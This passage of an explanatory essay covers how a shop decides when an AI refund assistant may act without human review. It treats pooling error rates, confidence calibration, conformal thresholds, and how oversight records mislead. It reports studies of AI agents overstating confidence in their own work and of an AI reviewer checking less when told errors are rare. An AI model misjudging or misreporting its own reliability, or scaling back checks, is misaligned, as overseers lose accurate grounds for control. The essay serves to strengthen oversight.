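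The expected error rate of 4 percent is below the break-even rate of 6 percent, so the assistant may handle its first foreign gift at once. If one of its first three refunds goes wrong, the estimate becomes 2/28, or 7.1 percent, and the shop goes back to escalating. Six more clean outcomes, from reviewed or shadow trials, would bring the estimate back below 6 percent.

| Outcomes on foreign gifts | Estimate from a uniform prior | Estimate with pooling |
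|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.0% |
| 1 error in 3 | 40% | 7.1% |
| 1 error in 9 | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 errors in 50 | 21.2% | 14.7% |
| 200 errors in 1,000 | 20.1% | 19.6% |

Using outcomes from related classes in this way is called pooling. It matters most when a class has few outcomes of its own and hardly matters after 1,000.

Under the pooled prior, there is a 23 percent chance that the error rate on foreign gifts is above 6 percent. A more cautious manager who wants that chance to be at most 5 percent needs 25 clean outcomes, compared with 48 under the uniform prior.

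The estimate of k is unreliable because it comes from only eight classes, so one unusual class can determine whether the shop reacts to an early error. If the shop had never opened the class with the 12 percent error rate, the same formula would give a mean of 2.9 percent and a prior worth 53 outcomes. One error in the first three refunds would then raise the estimate only to 4.5 percent, and the assistant would keep processing refunds.

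The calculation also needs long records in the related classes. If the assistant had the same 4 percent error rate in every class but each class had only 20 outcomes, the observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points by chance. A manager who ignored the role of chance would wrongly conclude that the classes differ a great deal.

### A class that only looks similar

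Suppose the shop starts refunding gift cards. The requests look like other refunds, but the assistant doesn't account for the rule that a customer who has spent part of a card can get back only the balance. As a result, it gets 20 percent of these refunds wrong. Under the pooled prior, the chance of an error rate that high is less than 0.5 percent.

If the shop learns every outcome promptly and lets the assistant act whenever the pooled estimate is below 6 percent, the assistant will handle about eight gift cards on average before people take over for good. This costs the shop about 87 dollars more than escalating them all. The extra cost is tolerable because the prior counts for only 25 outcomes, so a few errors can outweigh it. The more alike the old classes are, the stronger the prior is and the longer the shop takes to notice that a new class is different. If the eight related classes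 had all had error rates between 3 and 5 percent, the prior could have counted for more than 600 outcomes. The assistant would then have handled roughly 100 gift cards, at an extra cost of more than 1,000 dollars.

The manager can guard against this by allowing for a new class that has nothing in common with the others. Suppose the prior gives 90 percent of its weight to the pooled distribution and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over all error rates from 0 to 100 percent. The expected error rate for a new class is then 8.6 percent, so the shop escalates the first task. If the assistant's answer to that task is right, the estimate falls to 5.5 percent and the assistant may act. If it is wrong, the estimate rises to 42 percent, a much larger increase than under the pooled distribution alone, because an early error is much more likely in a class unlike the others.

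The value of the guard depends on how often similar-looking classes actually differ. If new classes have an error rate of either 4 or 20 percent, acting at once has the lower expected loss for the first task as long as fewer than one class in eight has the 20 percent rate. A shop that has opened only eight classes can't estimate that share well.

### How widely to draw a class

Pooling also makes the exact boundaries of a class less important. If the shop merges foreign gifts with ordinary refunds, it assumes the two have the same error rate, which amounts to an infinite k. If it keeps them separate, it uses no evidence from one to judge the other. A pooled estimate lies between these extremes, and how close it is to either one depends on the records.

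Recommender builders face a similar choice when they decide how many similar users, or neighbours, to base a prediction on. Herlocker and colleagues found that predictions from the 5 most similar people were off by 0.784 stars on average, compared with 0.752 for the 20 most similar. Using 100 people gave almost the same error as using 20. Weakly similar people also improved the predictions, as long as they were given less weight. When the researchers excluded everyone whose correlation with the user was below 0.5, the recommender could predict only 15 percent of the ratings. Its error on those ratings was 0.784 stars, compared with 0.686 when the weaker neighbours were kept.

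This suggests that the shop should borrow evidence from many loosely related classes rather than from one or two close matches. But the average error over thousands of film ratings can be low even if a few predictions are very bad, and the shop worries most about the one class where the assistant is badly wrong.

Splitting a class is worthwhile only if the parts require different decisions. Suppose the assistant gets 30 of 1,000 refunds wrong. If the error rate is 1 percent on 900 of the refunds and 21 percent on the other 100, the shop can save 1,200 dollars by escalating those 100. If the rates are 2.8 and 4.8 percent instead, the assistant should handle both groups, so the split makes no difference.

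The shop should choose how to split a class before it looks at the errors. If a manager cuts a class with a uniform 4 percent error rate into 20 groups of 10 tasks, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one group will have two or more errors, and so an apparent error rate of 20 percent or higher, purely by luck. Pooling also helps here, since it lowers the estimate for a group with two errors in 10 from 20 percent to 8.6 percent. That is still above the break-even rate, so the shop would escalate the group's tasks until it had seen more outcomes.

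### When holding back helps

A system's decisions should be better if it acts only on the cases it has most evidence about. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines when this is true for ranking systems such as recommenders, advertising auctions and hospital triage. The theorem concerns a system that acts when its confidence in a case is above a threshold and otherwise uses a default. Raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is at higher confidence.

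Doku acknowledges that the theorem is simple and puts more emphasis on explaining why the condition fails. He distinguishes structural uncertainty, which comes from missing data, from contextual uncertainty, which comes from changes in the world that the data don't capture. To compare them, he trained a film recommender and tested it on new users, new films, and later ratings. He measured confidence by the number of past ratings and removed the least certain predictions. The table shows the typical error in stars (the root mean square) for the remaining predictions.

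| Predictions removed | New users | New films | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 |

For new users, the error fell each time Doku removed more predictions. For new films it also fell, but too little to matter much in practice. For the later period, removing more than 10 percent of the predictions raised the average error of the rest, and the error went up as often as it did when Doku removed predictions at random. A person with hundreds of old ratings may have changed their tastes, and the number of ratings doesn't show this.

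Recalculating the thresholds on recent ratings didn't solve the problem, but using a different measure of confidence helped. When Doku trained five versions of the model and removed the predictions on which they disagreed most, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way. A measure based on how recent the ratings were also did better than the count. Combining the two did worse than recency alone because the count dominated the result.

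For the shop, this supports using the number of outcomes to decide about a new class, but not to decide whether an old record still applies. If the shop changes its returns policy, the assistant will still have 10,000 past outcomes for ordinary refunds, but it may get many new ones wrong. The evidence for the point about old records is limited, because it comes mainly from one set of film ratings and all of Doku's tests used stored data.

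Better accuracy on the remaining cases also doesn't mean the system should act on them. In another of Doku's tests, a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. It was right on 35 percent of all cases, on 93 percent of the 3 percent it was most confident about, and on 98.6 percent of the top 0.9 percent. Even the group with 93 percent accuracy should go to people at the shop's break-even error rate of 6 percent, because the model is wrong on 7 percent of it. Doku points out that the fallback in his setting is usually another automatic ranking, so the theorem leaves out what a person costs and how often a person is wrong.

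### People without a record

A new support worker has a cold start too. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that reads chest X-rays in a new hospital. To decide when to defer to the radiologists there, the system has to learn their strengths and weaknesses, but they can't label thousands of images just for that purpose. The paper proposes choosing which cases to show a person so that the system needs as few answers as possible to find out where they make mistakes.

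Charusaie and colleagues also compare two ways of building such a system. One trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, which requires the person's answers on the training cases. The other trains the classifier first and uses the person's answers only for the deferral rule. Training in two stages can give a worse result, but they prove that the largest possible loss from doing so shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the deferral rule. This is reassuring for an organization that buys a large finished model and can adjust only when the model hands a case to a person.

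*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether a person will be right on a new image. It bases the prediction on a summary of how that person tends to err, drawn from a small set of their past answers. Because one model learns from many people, it can adapt to someone who wasn't in the training data.

In one test, a simple image classifier was right 76.3 percent of the time and the experts about 82 percent. The combined system, trained on 100 labelled answers from each expert, was right about 89 percent of the time. The paper reports that 50 answers per expert were enough to close most of the gap to a system trained on complete records, and that this also held for unfamiliar experts.

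The experts, however, were simulated. Each was always right on eight of the ten kinds of image and always wrong on the other two, a pattern that is easy to detect from a few examples. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent mistakes in the first few answers can seriously damage the results, and a real recruit who is tired or in a hurry will make them. When the simulated experts knew only two of the ten kinds, the combined system did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points depending on the version.

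The shop can apply its own pooling method to staff. Suppose records of past recruits suggest a prior worth 20 outcomes with a 10 percent error rate. The break-even rate for escalating to a new recruit is then 15 percent. If the recruit gets ten tasks right, their expected error rate falls to 6.7 percent and the break-even rate to 11.7 percent. An assistant with one error in its first three foreign gifts has an expected error rate of 7.1 percent, so the shop should escalate the next foreign gift if an experienced person is free, but let the assistant act if only the recruit is free.

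## Using the system's own confidence in place of a record

Pooling gives every foreign gift the same estimated error rate. The assistant also produces a confidence score for each case, starting with the first. For the sweater refund, the score was 0.97. If the shop could read that as a 3 percent chance of error, which is half the break-even rate, it would need no past outcomes.

### Calibration and ranking

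A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. It ranks well if wrong cases tend to get lower scores than right ones. Researchers often measure ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A score can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the assistant uses only three scores on some class of tasks:

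| Score | Share of tasks | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 99% |
| 97% | 20% | 92% |
| 95% | 10% | 70% |

All three scores are above the confidence threshold of 94 percent, so if the assistant took them at face value, it would act on every task and get 5.3 percent wrong, at an average cost of 4.24 dollars a task. The scores are too high, but they rank the tasks correctly, so a shop that knows the last column can raise the threshold to 98 percent and escalate the 30 percent of tasks that score below it. That lowers the average cost to 2 dollars a task.

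A second assistant with the same error rate might give every task a score of 94.7 percent. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop couldn't use them to tell which tasks to escalate, and the cost would stay at 4.24 dollars.

The shop can correct the first assistant's scores only because it has outcomes for the last column. It has no outcomes for foreign gifts. A good ranking would show which gifts to escalate first, but not how many to escalate. Without outcomes, the shop would need a score that stays calibrated on tasks nobody has checked.

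### How well stated confidence holds up

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence but were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

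In one set of questions, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, but the true chance of being right was 9.6 percent. Accuracy fell faster than confidence as the questions got harder. If foreign gifts are harder than ordinary refunds, the assistant's confidence scores for them will probably be too high, even if its scores for ordinary refunds are accurate.

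Some models' confidence matches their accuracy much better than others'. On the age questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.7 percentage points for models sold as reasoning models and 15 points for the rest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a model that guesses among four options with 25 percent confidence each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, but five models scored worse than the guesser. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

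Agents that carry out long tasks seem to be worse at judging their own work than models that answer single questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished code was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
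|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A standard statistical correction cut the average calibration gap for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 percentage points to 1. The correction needs known outcomes, and it rescales the scores without changing their order, so they would still hardly separate good code from bad.

Asking several models didn't help either. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before the work began, whether the attempt would succeed. All three agreed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made it less overconfident, though GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its scores for good and bad code about equally.

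A count of steps can be as informative as an agent's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that their confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar weakness in two small untrained agents. Early in a task, their confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.83, but for attempts at the same task, the AUROC fell to 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other. A score like this may help the shop notice that foreign gifts are hard, but not identify which ones the assistant got wrong.

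Calibrated scores for single steps don't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. If a refund takes ten steps and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole refund has a 99 percent chance of being right if all the errors fall in the same cases, but only a 90 percent chance if they never coincide. The shop therefore can't tell from the step scores alone whether the refund's chance is above its limit of 94 percent.

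### Training a model to give better scores

Developers can train models to state more accurate probabilities, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of task. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on mathematics and found that calibration improved on two sets of science and trivia questions, but it still describes calibration outside the training material as challenging. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate predictors of a model's accuracy could improve calibration on familiar material, but the gains did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions.

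Correcting a system's confidence scores can even make them less reliable on other kinds of tasks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares several ways to derive confidence from how often a model's answers agree. One version was well calibrated on questions like those used to fit it, but did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities on a different kind of mathematics. If the shop corrects the assistant's scores using ordinary refunds, it can't assume the correction will help with foreign gifts.

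### Selective prediction with a guaranteed error rate

Once the shop has some outcomes, it can use the score to pick out part of a class. In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and declines the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. The aim is to set a score threshold that lets the system answer as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk below a limit.

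Suppose the shop fixes a threshold of 0.95 and runs 200 reviewed trials of foreign gifts. The assistant's score is above the threshold in 80 of them, and one of those 80 refunds is wrong. The exact 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is then just under 6 percent, so the assistant may act on future gifts that score above 0.95, even if it got 30 of the other 120 wrong. Without the score, the shop would have to judge all 200 trials together, and the assistant would have failed with 31 errors.

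The score makes part of a difficult class usable, but the shop still needs 49 clean outcomes above the threshold. If only 40 percent of gifts score that high, collecting those outcomes takes about 123 trials, or about four years at 30 foreign gifts a year.

Trying several thresholds on the same outcomes calls for the same correction as testing several classes. With five thresholds, each needs 75 clean outcomes instead of 49. The shop could instead choose a threshold using one set of cases and test it on another.

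*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome. This could help when conditions change, but the early adjustments rely on feedback from answers that have already taken effect, so any mistaken refunds in that period would cost the shop money.

### Conformal prediction and the number 19

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee and can need fewer cases. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) credits the general method to Vovk and colleagues (2005) and the practical "split" version to Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002).

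A foreign gift has four possible answers, because the assistant can pay either of two people at either of two days' exchange rates. Suppose it gives each answer a probability. The split method then works as follows:

1. Take n past gifts whose right answers the shop knows, called the calibration cases.
2. For each one, record how surprising the right answer was, as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave it.
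3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the accepted chance of a miss.
4. For a new gift, keep every answer whose value is no larger than that cutoff.

With 19 calibration cases and α at 5 percent, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the cutoff is the largest of the 19 values. If the lowest probability the assistant gave to a right answer in those cases was 20 percent, the method keeps every answer with at least that probability. For a new gift with probabilities of 75, 15, 6 and 4 percent, only one answer remains, so the assistant can act. If the probabilities are 55, 35, 6 and 4 percent, two answers remain, so the assistant refers the case to a person.

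If the new gift comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the most surprising right answer, so the new gift's right answer falls outside the set at most 1 time in 20. The guarantee depends only on how the right answers rank by surprise, so the assistant's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If they are poor, the sets become larger and the shop escalates more.

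The smallest useful sample follows from step 3. Position k must exist among the n sorted values, so (n + 1)(1 − α) can't exceed n, which gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The minimum is 19 cases for a 95 percent guarantee and 99 for a 99 percent guarantee. With 18 cases at 95 percent, k is 19, one more than the number of values, so there is no cutoff and the method has to keep all four answers. That set certainly contains the right answer, but it is useless because it rules nothing out. For the shop's limit of 6 percent, the minimum is 16 cases.

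This method needs only 19 cases, while the zero-failure test needs 59 clean outcomes for a 5 percent limit, because the 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 cases the shop might have drawn. If no two values are equal, there is a 0.95^19, or 38 percent, chance of drawing a set whose cutoff misses more than 5 percent of future gifts. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 59 cases, the same number as in the zero-failure test.

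The guarantee also only loosely limits errors among the refunds the assistant makes alone. Suppose that in 100 gifts the set has one answer 20 times and several answers 80 times, and that it misses the right answer 5 times. All five misses could be among the 20 gifts with a single answer, so the assistant could get 25 percent of its own refunds wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes this distinction and instead limits the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate the shop needs.

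### An average over familiar cases

Both kinds of guarantee hold on average across cases like the calibration cases. Suppose the shop calibrates on all its refunds together, and 2 percent of them are foreign gifts. If the sets contain the right answer for 97 percent of the other refunds, they can miss it for every foreign gift and still contain it 95 percent of the time overall.

If the calibration cases include no foreign gifts, the guarantee does not cover them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* acknowledges that its formal guarantee no longer holds when the data shifts between calibration and testing. The shop could calibrate separately for foreign gifts, but only after getting through the cold start, because it would need at least 19 of them with known answers.

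### READY

READY, which Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, shows what is needed to turn stated confidence into a tested escalation rule. Each of 16 agent systems read patient records and answered 750 audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each question, the system chose one of four verdicts (yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate") and stated its confidence. Cases with confidence below a threshold went to a clinician.

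The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that required the least review while keeping the reliability of the whole system, agent and clinicians together, at least 5 percentage points above a target. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the second half. It qualified only if the 95 percent lower bound on the system's reliability on that half reached the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95 percent of the thresholds qualified with the 5-point margin and only 46 percent without it, because a threshold that only just meets a target on one set of cases often misses it on the next.

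The table shows five of the systems at a target of 76 percent. The first column of figures comes from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
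| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | cannot qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60). Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, so few thresholds were available, and the only one that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician.

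Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of the escalated cases right, but no clinician reviewed them. Sonnet 5 kept 264 of the 375 test cases and got about 84 percent of them right, which contributes 59 percentage points to its 85.6 percent reliability. The other 27 points come from multiplying the 29.6 percent of cases it escalated by the assumed 90 percent. The lower bound accounts for chance variation only in the 59 points from cases Sonnet 5 kept.

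The last column of the table shows how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system's fixed threshold to qualify. GPT-5.6-Luna's threshold would fail if reviewers were right 88 percent of the time instead of 90. When the researchers assumed 80 percent accuracy and chose new thresholds, the average share of cases sent for review across all systems and targets rose from 53 to 76 percent. Reviewers may well fall short of 90 percent, because they get the cases the agent was least sure of, which may be hard for people too.

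A system can also qualify at 76 percent while making far more errors than the shop could accept. Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 16 percent of the cases it kept. At the shop's prices, each case it kept would have cost $13 on average, compared with $4.80 for an escalation.

The results for separate verdicts are the most useful for a cold start. When the systems answered "yes", their average confidence was 89 percent and they were right 86 percent of the time. When they answered "indeterminate: medically ambiguous", their average confidence was still 80 percent, but they were right only 34 percent of the time. Within each verdict, answers given with higher confidence tended to be more accurate, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.67, but the same confidence score corresponded to quite different accuracy depending on the verdict.

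The researchers also tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician, regardless of the systems' confidence. It needed slightly less review on average, 49 percent of cases instead of 53, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The systems' past accuracy on a kind of verdict provided information that their confidence did not.

### LEASH

A company with too few outcomes to estimate an error rate can still decide how many tasks to escalate. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with agents that operate a computer, though no person is involved. A small, cheap model starts each task and, if it seems likely to fail, hands over to a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.

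The method measures whether the small model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, are closer to those from its past failures or its past successes. It doesn't ask the model for its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It found that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, and that this information is nearly unrelated to the confidence they state.

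LEASH sets its thresholds from reference tasks that the small model has already attempted. Suppose a company wants to hand over 40 percent of tasks, half of them before work starts. The first threshold is the score that 20 percent of the reference tasks exceed at the start. A quarter of the remaining 80 percent must then be handed over after work starts, so the second threshold is the score that a quarter of those tasks exceed at their highest-scoring step. LEASH uses the highest score because a single score above the threshold triggers the handover.

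These thresholds fix an escalation rate, not an error rate. The company would hand over 40 percent of the reference tasks whether the small model failed on 1 percent of them or 50 percent. A fixed escalation rate would suit a shop whose staff can take a fixed share of refunds, but it can't show that the remaining refunds meet the 6 percent limit.

On a set of computer tasks, the best combination succeeded 73.7 percent of the time while handing over 64 percent of tasks. Opus 5 alone succeeded 72.9 percent of the time and cost more. Handing over a similar share of tasks at random gave a success rate of 61.7 percent. About half the advantage over random choice came from a later stage, in which the small model monitors the stronger one and can make it reconsider an action; without that stage, the success rate was 67.9 percent.

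Handing a task to a stronger model avoids the wait for a person, but the stronger model also fails on more than a quarter of these tasks. Wang and colleagues note that their score estimates the small model's risk of failure, not the benefit of handing over. When both models struggle with the same task, the risk can be high and the benefit small.

LEASH also needs a record, because someone has to know which reference tasks succeeded. With 40 reference tasks, the AUROC of the starting score averaged 0.70 for one small model and 0.63 for another, but it varied a good deal with the choice of tasks. With 99, the averages rose to 0.77 and 0.70, and the scores varied much less. A company that uses a provider's model also usually can't read the hidden states that LEASH needs.

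## When the record misleads

The shop wants 49 clean outcomes before it lets the assistant handle foreign gifts alone. Those outcomes have to show how the assistant performs without review, but the shop usually collects them while a person is checking the assistant's work.

### Corrected and raw success

Suppose the assistant gets 10 percent of foreign gifts wrong, and the support worker who reviews its proposals catches 70 percent of those errors. Only 3 percent of customers then receive a wrong refund. The chance that 49 outcomes are all correct is 22 percent if the shop counts the refunds it paid, but 0.6 percent if it counts the refunds the assistant proposed.

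Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In the paper's worked example, the agent's own success rate is 66.7 percent and a reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors. The success rate after correction is

66.7 + 0.7 × 33.3 = 90 percent

so the agent looks 1.35 times as good as it is. If a company removed the reviewer because of the 90 percent, its error rate would rise from 10 to 33.3 percent.

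The 66.7 percent estimate is deliberately cautious. The agent's true success rate in the example is 80 percent, but old evidence fades toward zero in the model. If the calculation started from 80 percent, the corrected rate would be 94 percent and the ratio about 1.18.

Azevedo recommends keeping separate records of an agent's results before and after correction, and basing its autonomy only on the uncorrected ones. In the paper's simulations, a policy that used corrected results gave agents 36 percent too much authority. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, so they don't show how large the effect is in real workplaces. But any reviewer who catches more errors than they introduce will make the final results better than the agent's own.

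Even a record of the assistant's original proposals leaves out some errors. In the shop's example, the support worker corrects 7 percent of proposals and approves another 3 percent that are wrong, which the shop records as right. The worker therefore catches 70 percent of errors, so to show that the true error rate is below 6 percent, the shop must show that the correction rate is below 4.2 percent. This takes 70 clean outcomes instead of 49, and the shop must already know what share of errors the worker catches.

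### Reviewed trials, shadow trials and random audits

The shop can avoid some of these problems by choosing a different way to collect outcomes.

| | Reviewed trial | Shadow trial | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees first | The assistant's proposal | Only the customer's request | A refund the assistant has already made |
| Errors the shop misses | Those the reviewer approves | Those the person makes too | Those the auditor approves, and all errors outside the sample |
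| When the shop finds an error | Before payment | Before payment | Usually after payment |
| Daily cost at 40 tasks | $160 | $160 plus comparison | $8 if the shop audits 5% |

A shadow trial keeps a support worker from approving a plausible proposal without thinking, because there is no proposal to approve. The shop will still miss an error if the assistant and the support worker follow the same outdated policy memo.

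Of these methods, only random audits measure work the assistant did alone. An auditor who sees the assistant's refund first may accept it as readily as a reviewer would, so the auditor should work out the correct refund before seeing what the assistant paid. Shadow trials are still the best choice for a new class, but the shop should switch to random audits once it promotes the class.

### Outcomes nobody sees

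Suppose the shop checks the assistant's answers only on tasks the assistant escalates. If the assistant is confident about the wrong exchange rate, it never escalates those refunds and the shop never sees the errors. Complaints will miss some of them too, because customers will probably write in if they receive 20 dollars too little but not if they receive 20 dollars too much.

A record of past outcomes can mislead when earlier decisions determined which outcomes it includes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail, the main example in a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial or commit another crime if released. Nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done, so the data include these outcomes only for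 defendants whom earlier judges released.

Missing outcomes can leave the error rate almost entirely unknown. If staff checked 100 of 1,000 refunds and found two errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 90.2 percent. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the other 900. For example, if their error rate is at most three times that of the checked refunds, the overall rate is at most 5.6 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for such cases instead of filling in the missing outcomes from the observed ones.

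*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to get a single figure instead of a range. Among cases that look the same in the record, those with known outcomes must not differ from the rest. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being checked. The first assumption fails if a support worker chooses which refunds to check because they seem odd for reasons the record doesn't contain. The second fails if nobody ever checks the refunds the AI is confident about.

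De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't work here, even when the decision makers knew only what was in the record. Their alternative uses cases on which experts consistently agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that if several experts consistently reject a kind of case, the method assumes a bad outcome. At the shop, this would mean assuming that the assistant fails on any refund that every support worker refuses to leave to it. That might be right, but if the workers share a prejudice against the assistant, the method would treat that prejudice as evidence that the assistant fails.

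Another remedy is to compare decision makers who differ in strictness. If defendants go to strict and lenient judges roughly at random, the lenient judges' releases show what happens to some people whom the strict judges would have kept in jail. The shop could compare two support workers in the same way if one checks many more of the assistant's refunds than the other.

The shop also has a simpler option that a court can hardly use, which is to choose cases at random. It doesn't have to audit every kind of refund at the same rate, as long as it corrects for the difference. Suppose the assistant handles 800 refunds with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. The shop audits 20 of the first group and finds one error, then audits 40 of the second and finds eight. A plain count gives nine errors in 60, or 15 percent. But each audit in the first group represents 40 refunds and each in the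 second represents five, so the estimated error rate is

(1 × 40 + 8 × 5)/1,000 = 8 percent

The shop should audit more of the high-confidence group before relying on the estimate, because one more error there would raise it to 12 percent.

### Reviewers who stop checking

A reviewer's approvals are weak evidence if the reviewer has stopped checking the work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and in the same projects, approval rates for changes written by people fell.

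Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation than justified trust alone for the rise in approvals and the drop in comments. But better code would have the same effects, and they had no measure of code quality, although the agents received updates during the period. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the code may just have waited longer in a queue.

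The shop would have the same difficulty interpreting its own record. Suppose the assistant always gets 8 percent of a class wrong, but its reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 to 50 percent. The share of proposals the reviewer corrects then falls from 7.2 to 4 percent, so the assistant's error rate appears to have dropped from above the break-even rate to below it.

Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that escalating more can make a system less safe, because a tired reviewer keeps approving.

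Better displays may not be enough to make reviews accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people missed small but important errors when reading through an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The shop therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review is accurate.

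Checking less can also be sensible, because a thorough check isn't worth the effort if errors are rare enough. But if a reviewer skips checks because they believe the assistant seldom makes mistakes, the shop loses the evidence that could show the reviewer is wrong.

An AI reviewer may respond to the same incentive. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial drafts. The researchers set prices so that a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5 percent. The model looked up more figures when they told it the error rate was higher. The experiment tested only one model and no people, but it suggests that a shop can't assume an AI reviewer will check everything equally.

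### Planting known errors

The shop can measure a reviewer's catch rate by adding wrong proposals on purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) on agents at banks and similar companies, recommends this. The system blocks each planted proposal from taking effect, even if the reviewer misses it. The draft also looks at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the log shows that people approve by reflex, the draft classifies the agent as working without approval of each action, even if its settings require that approval.

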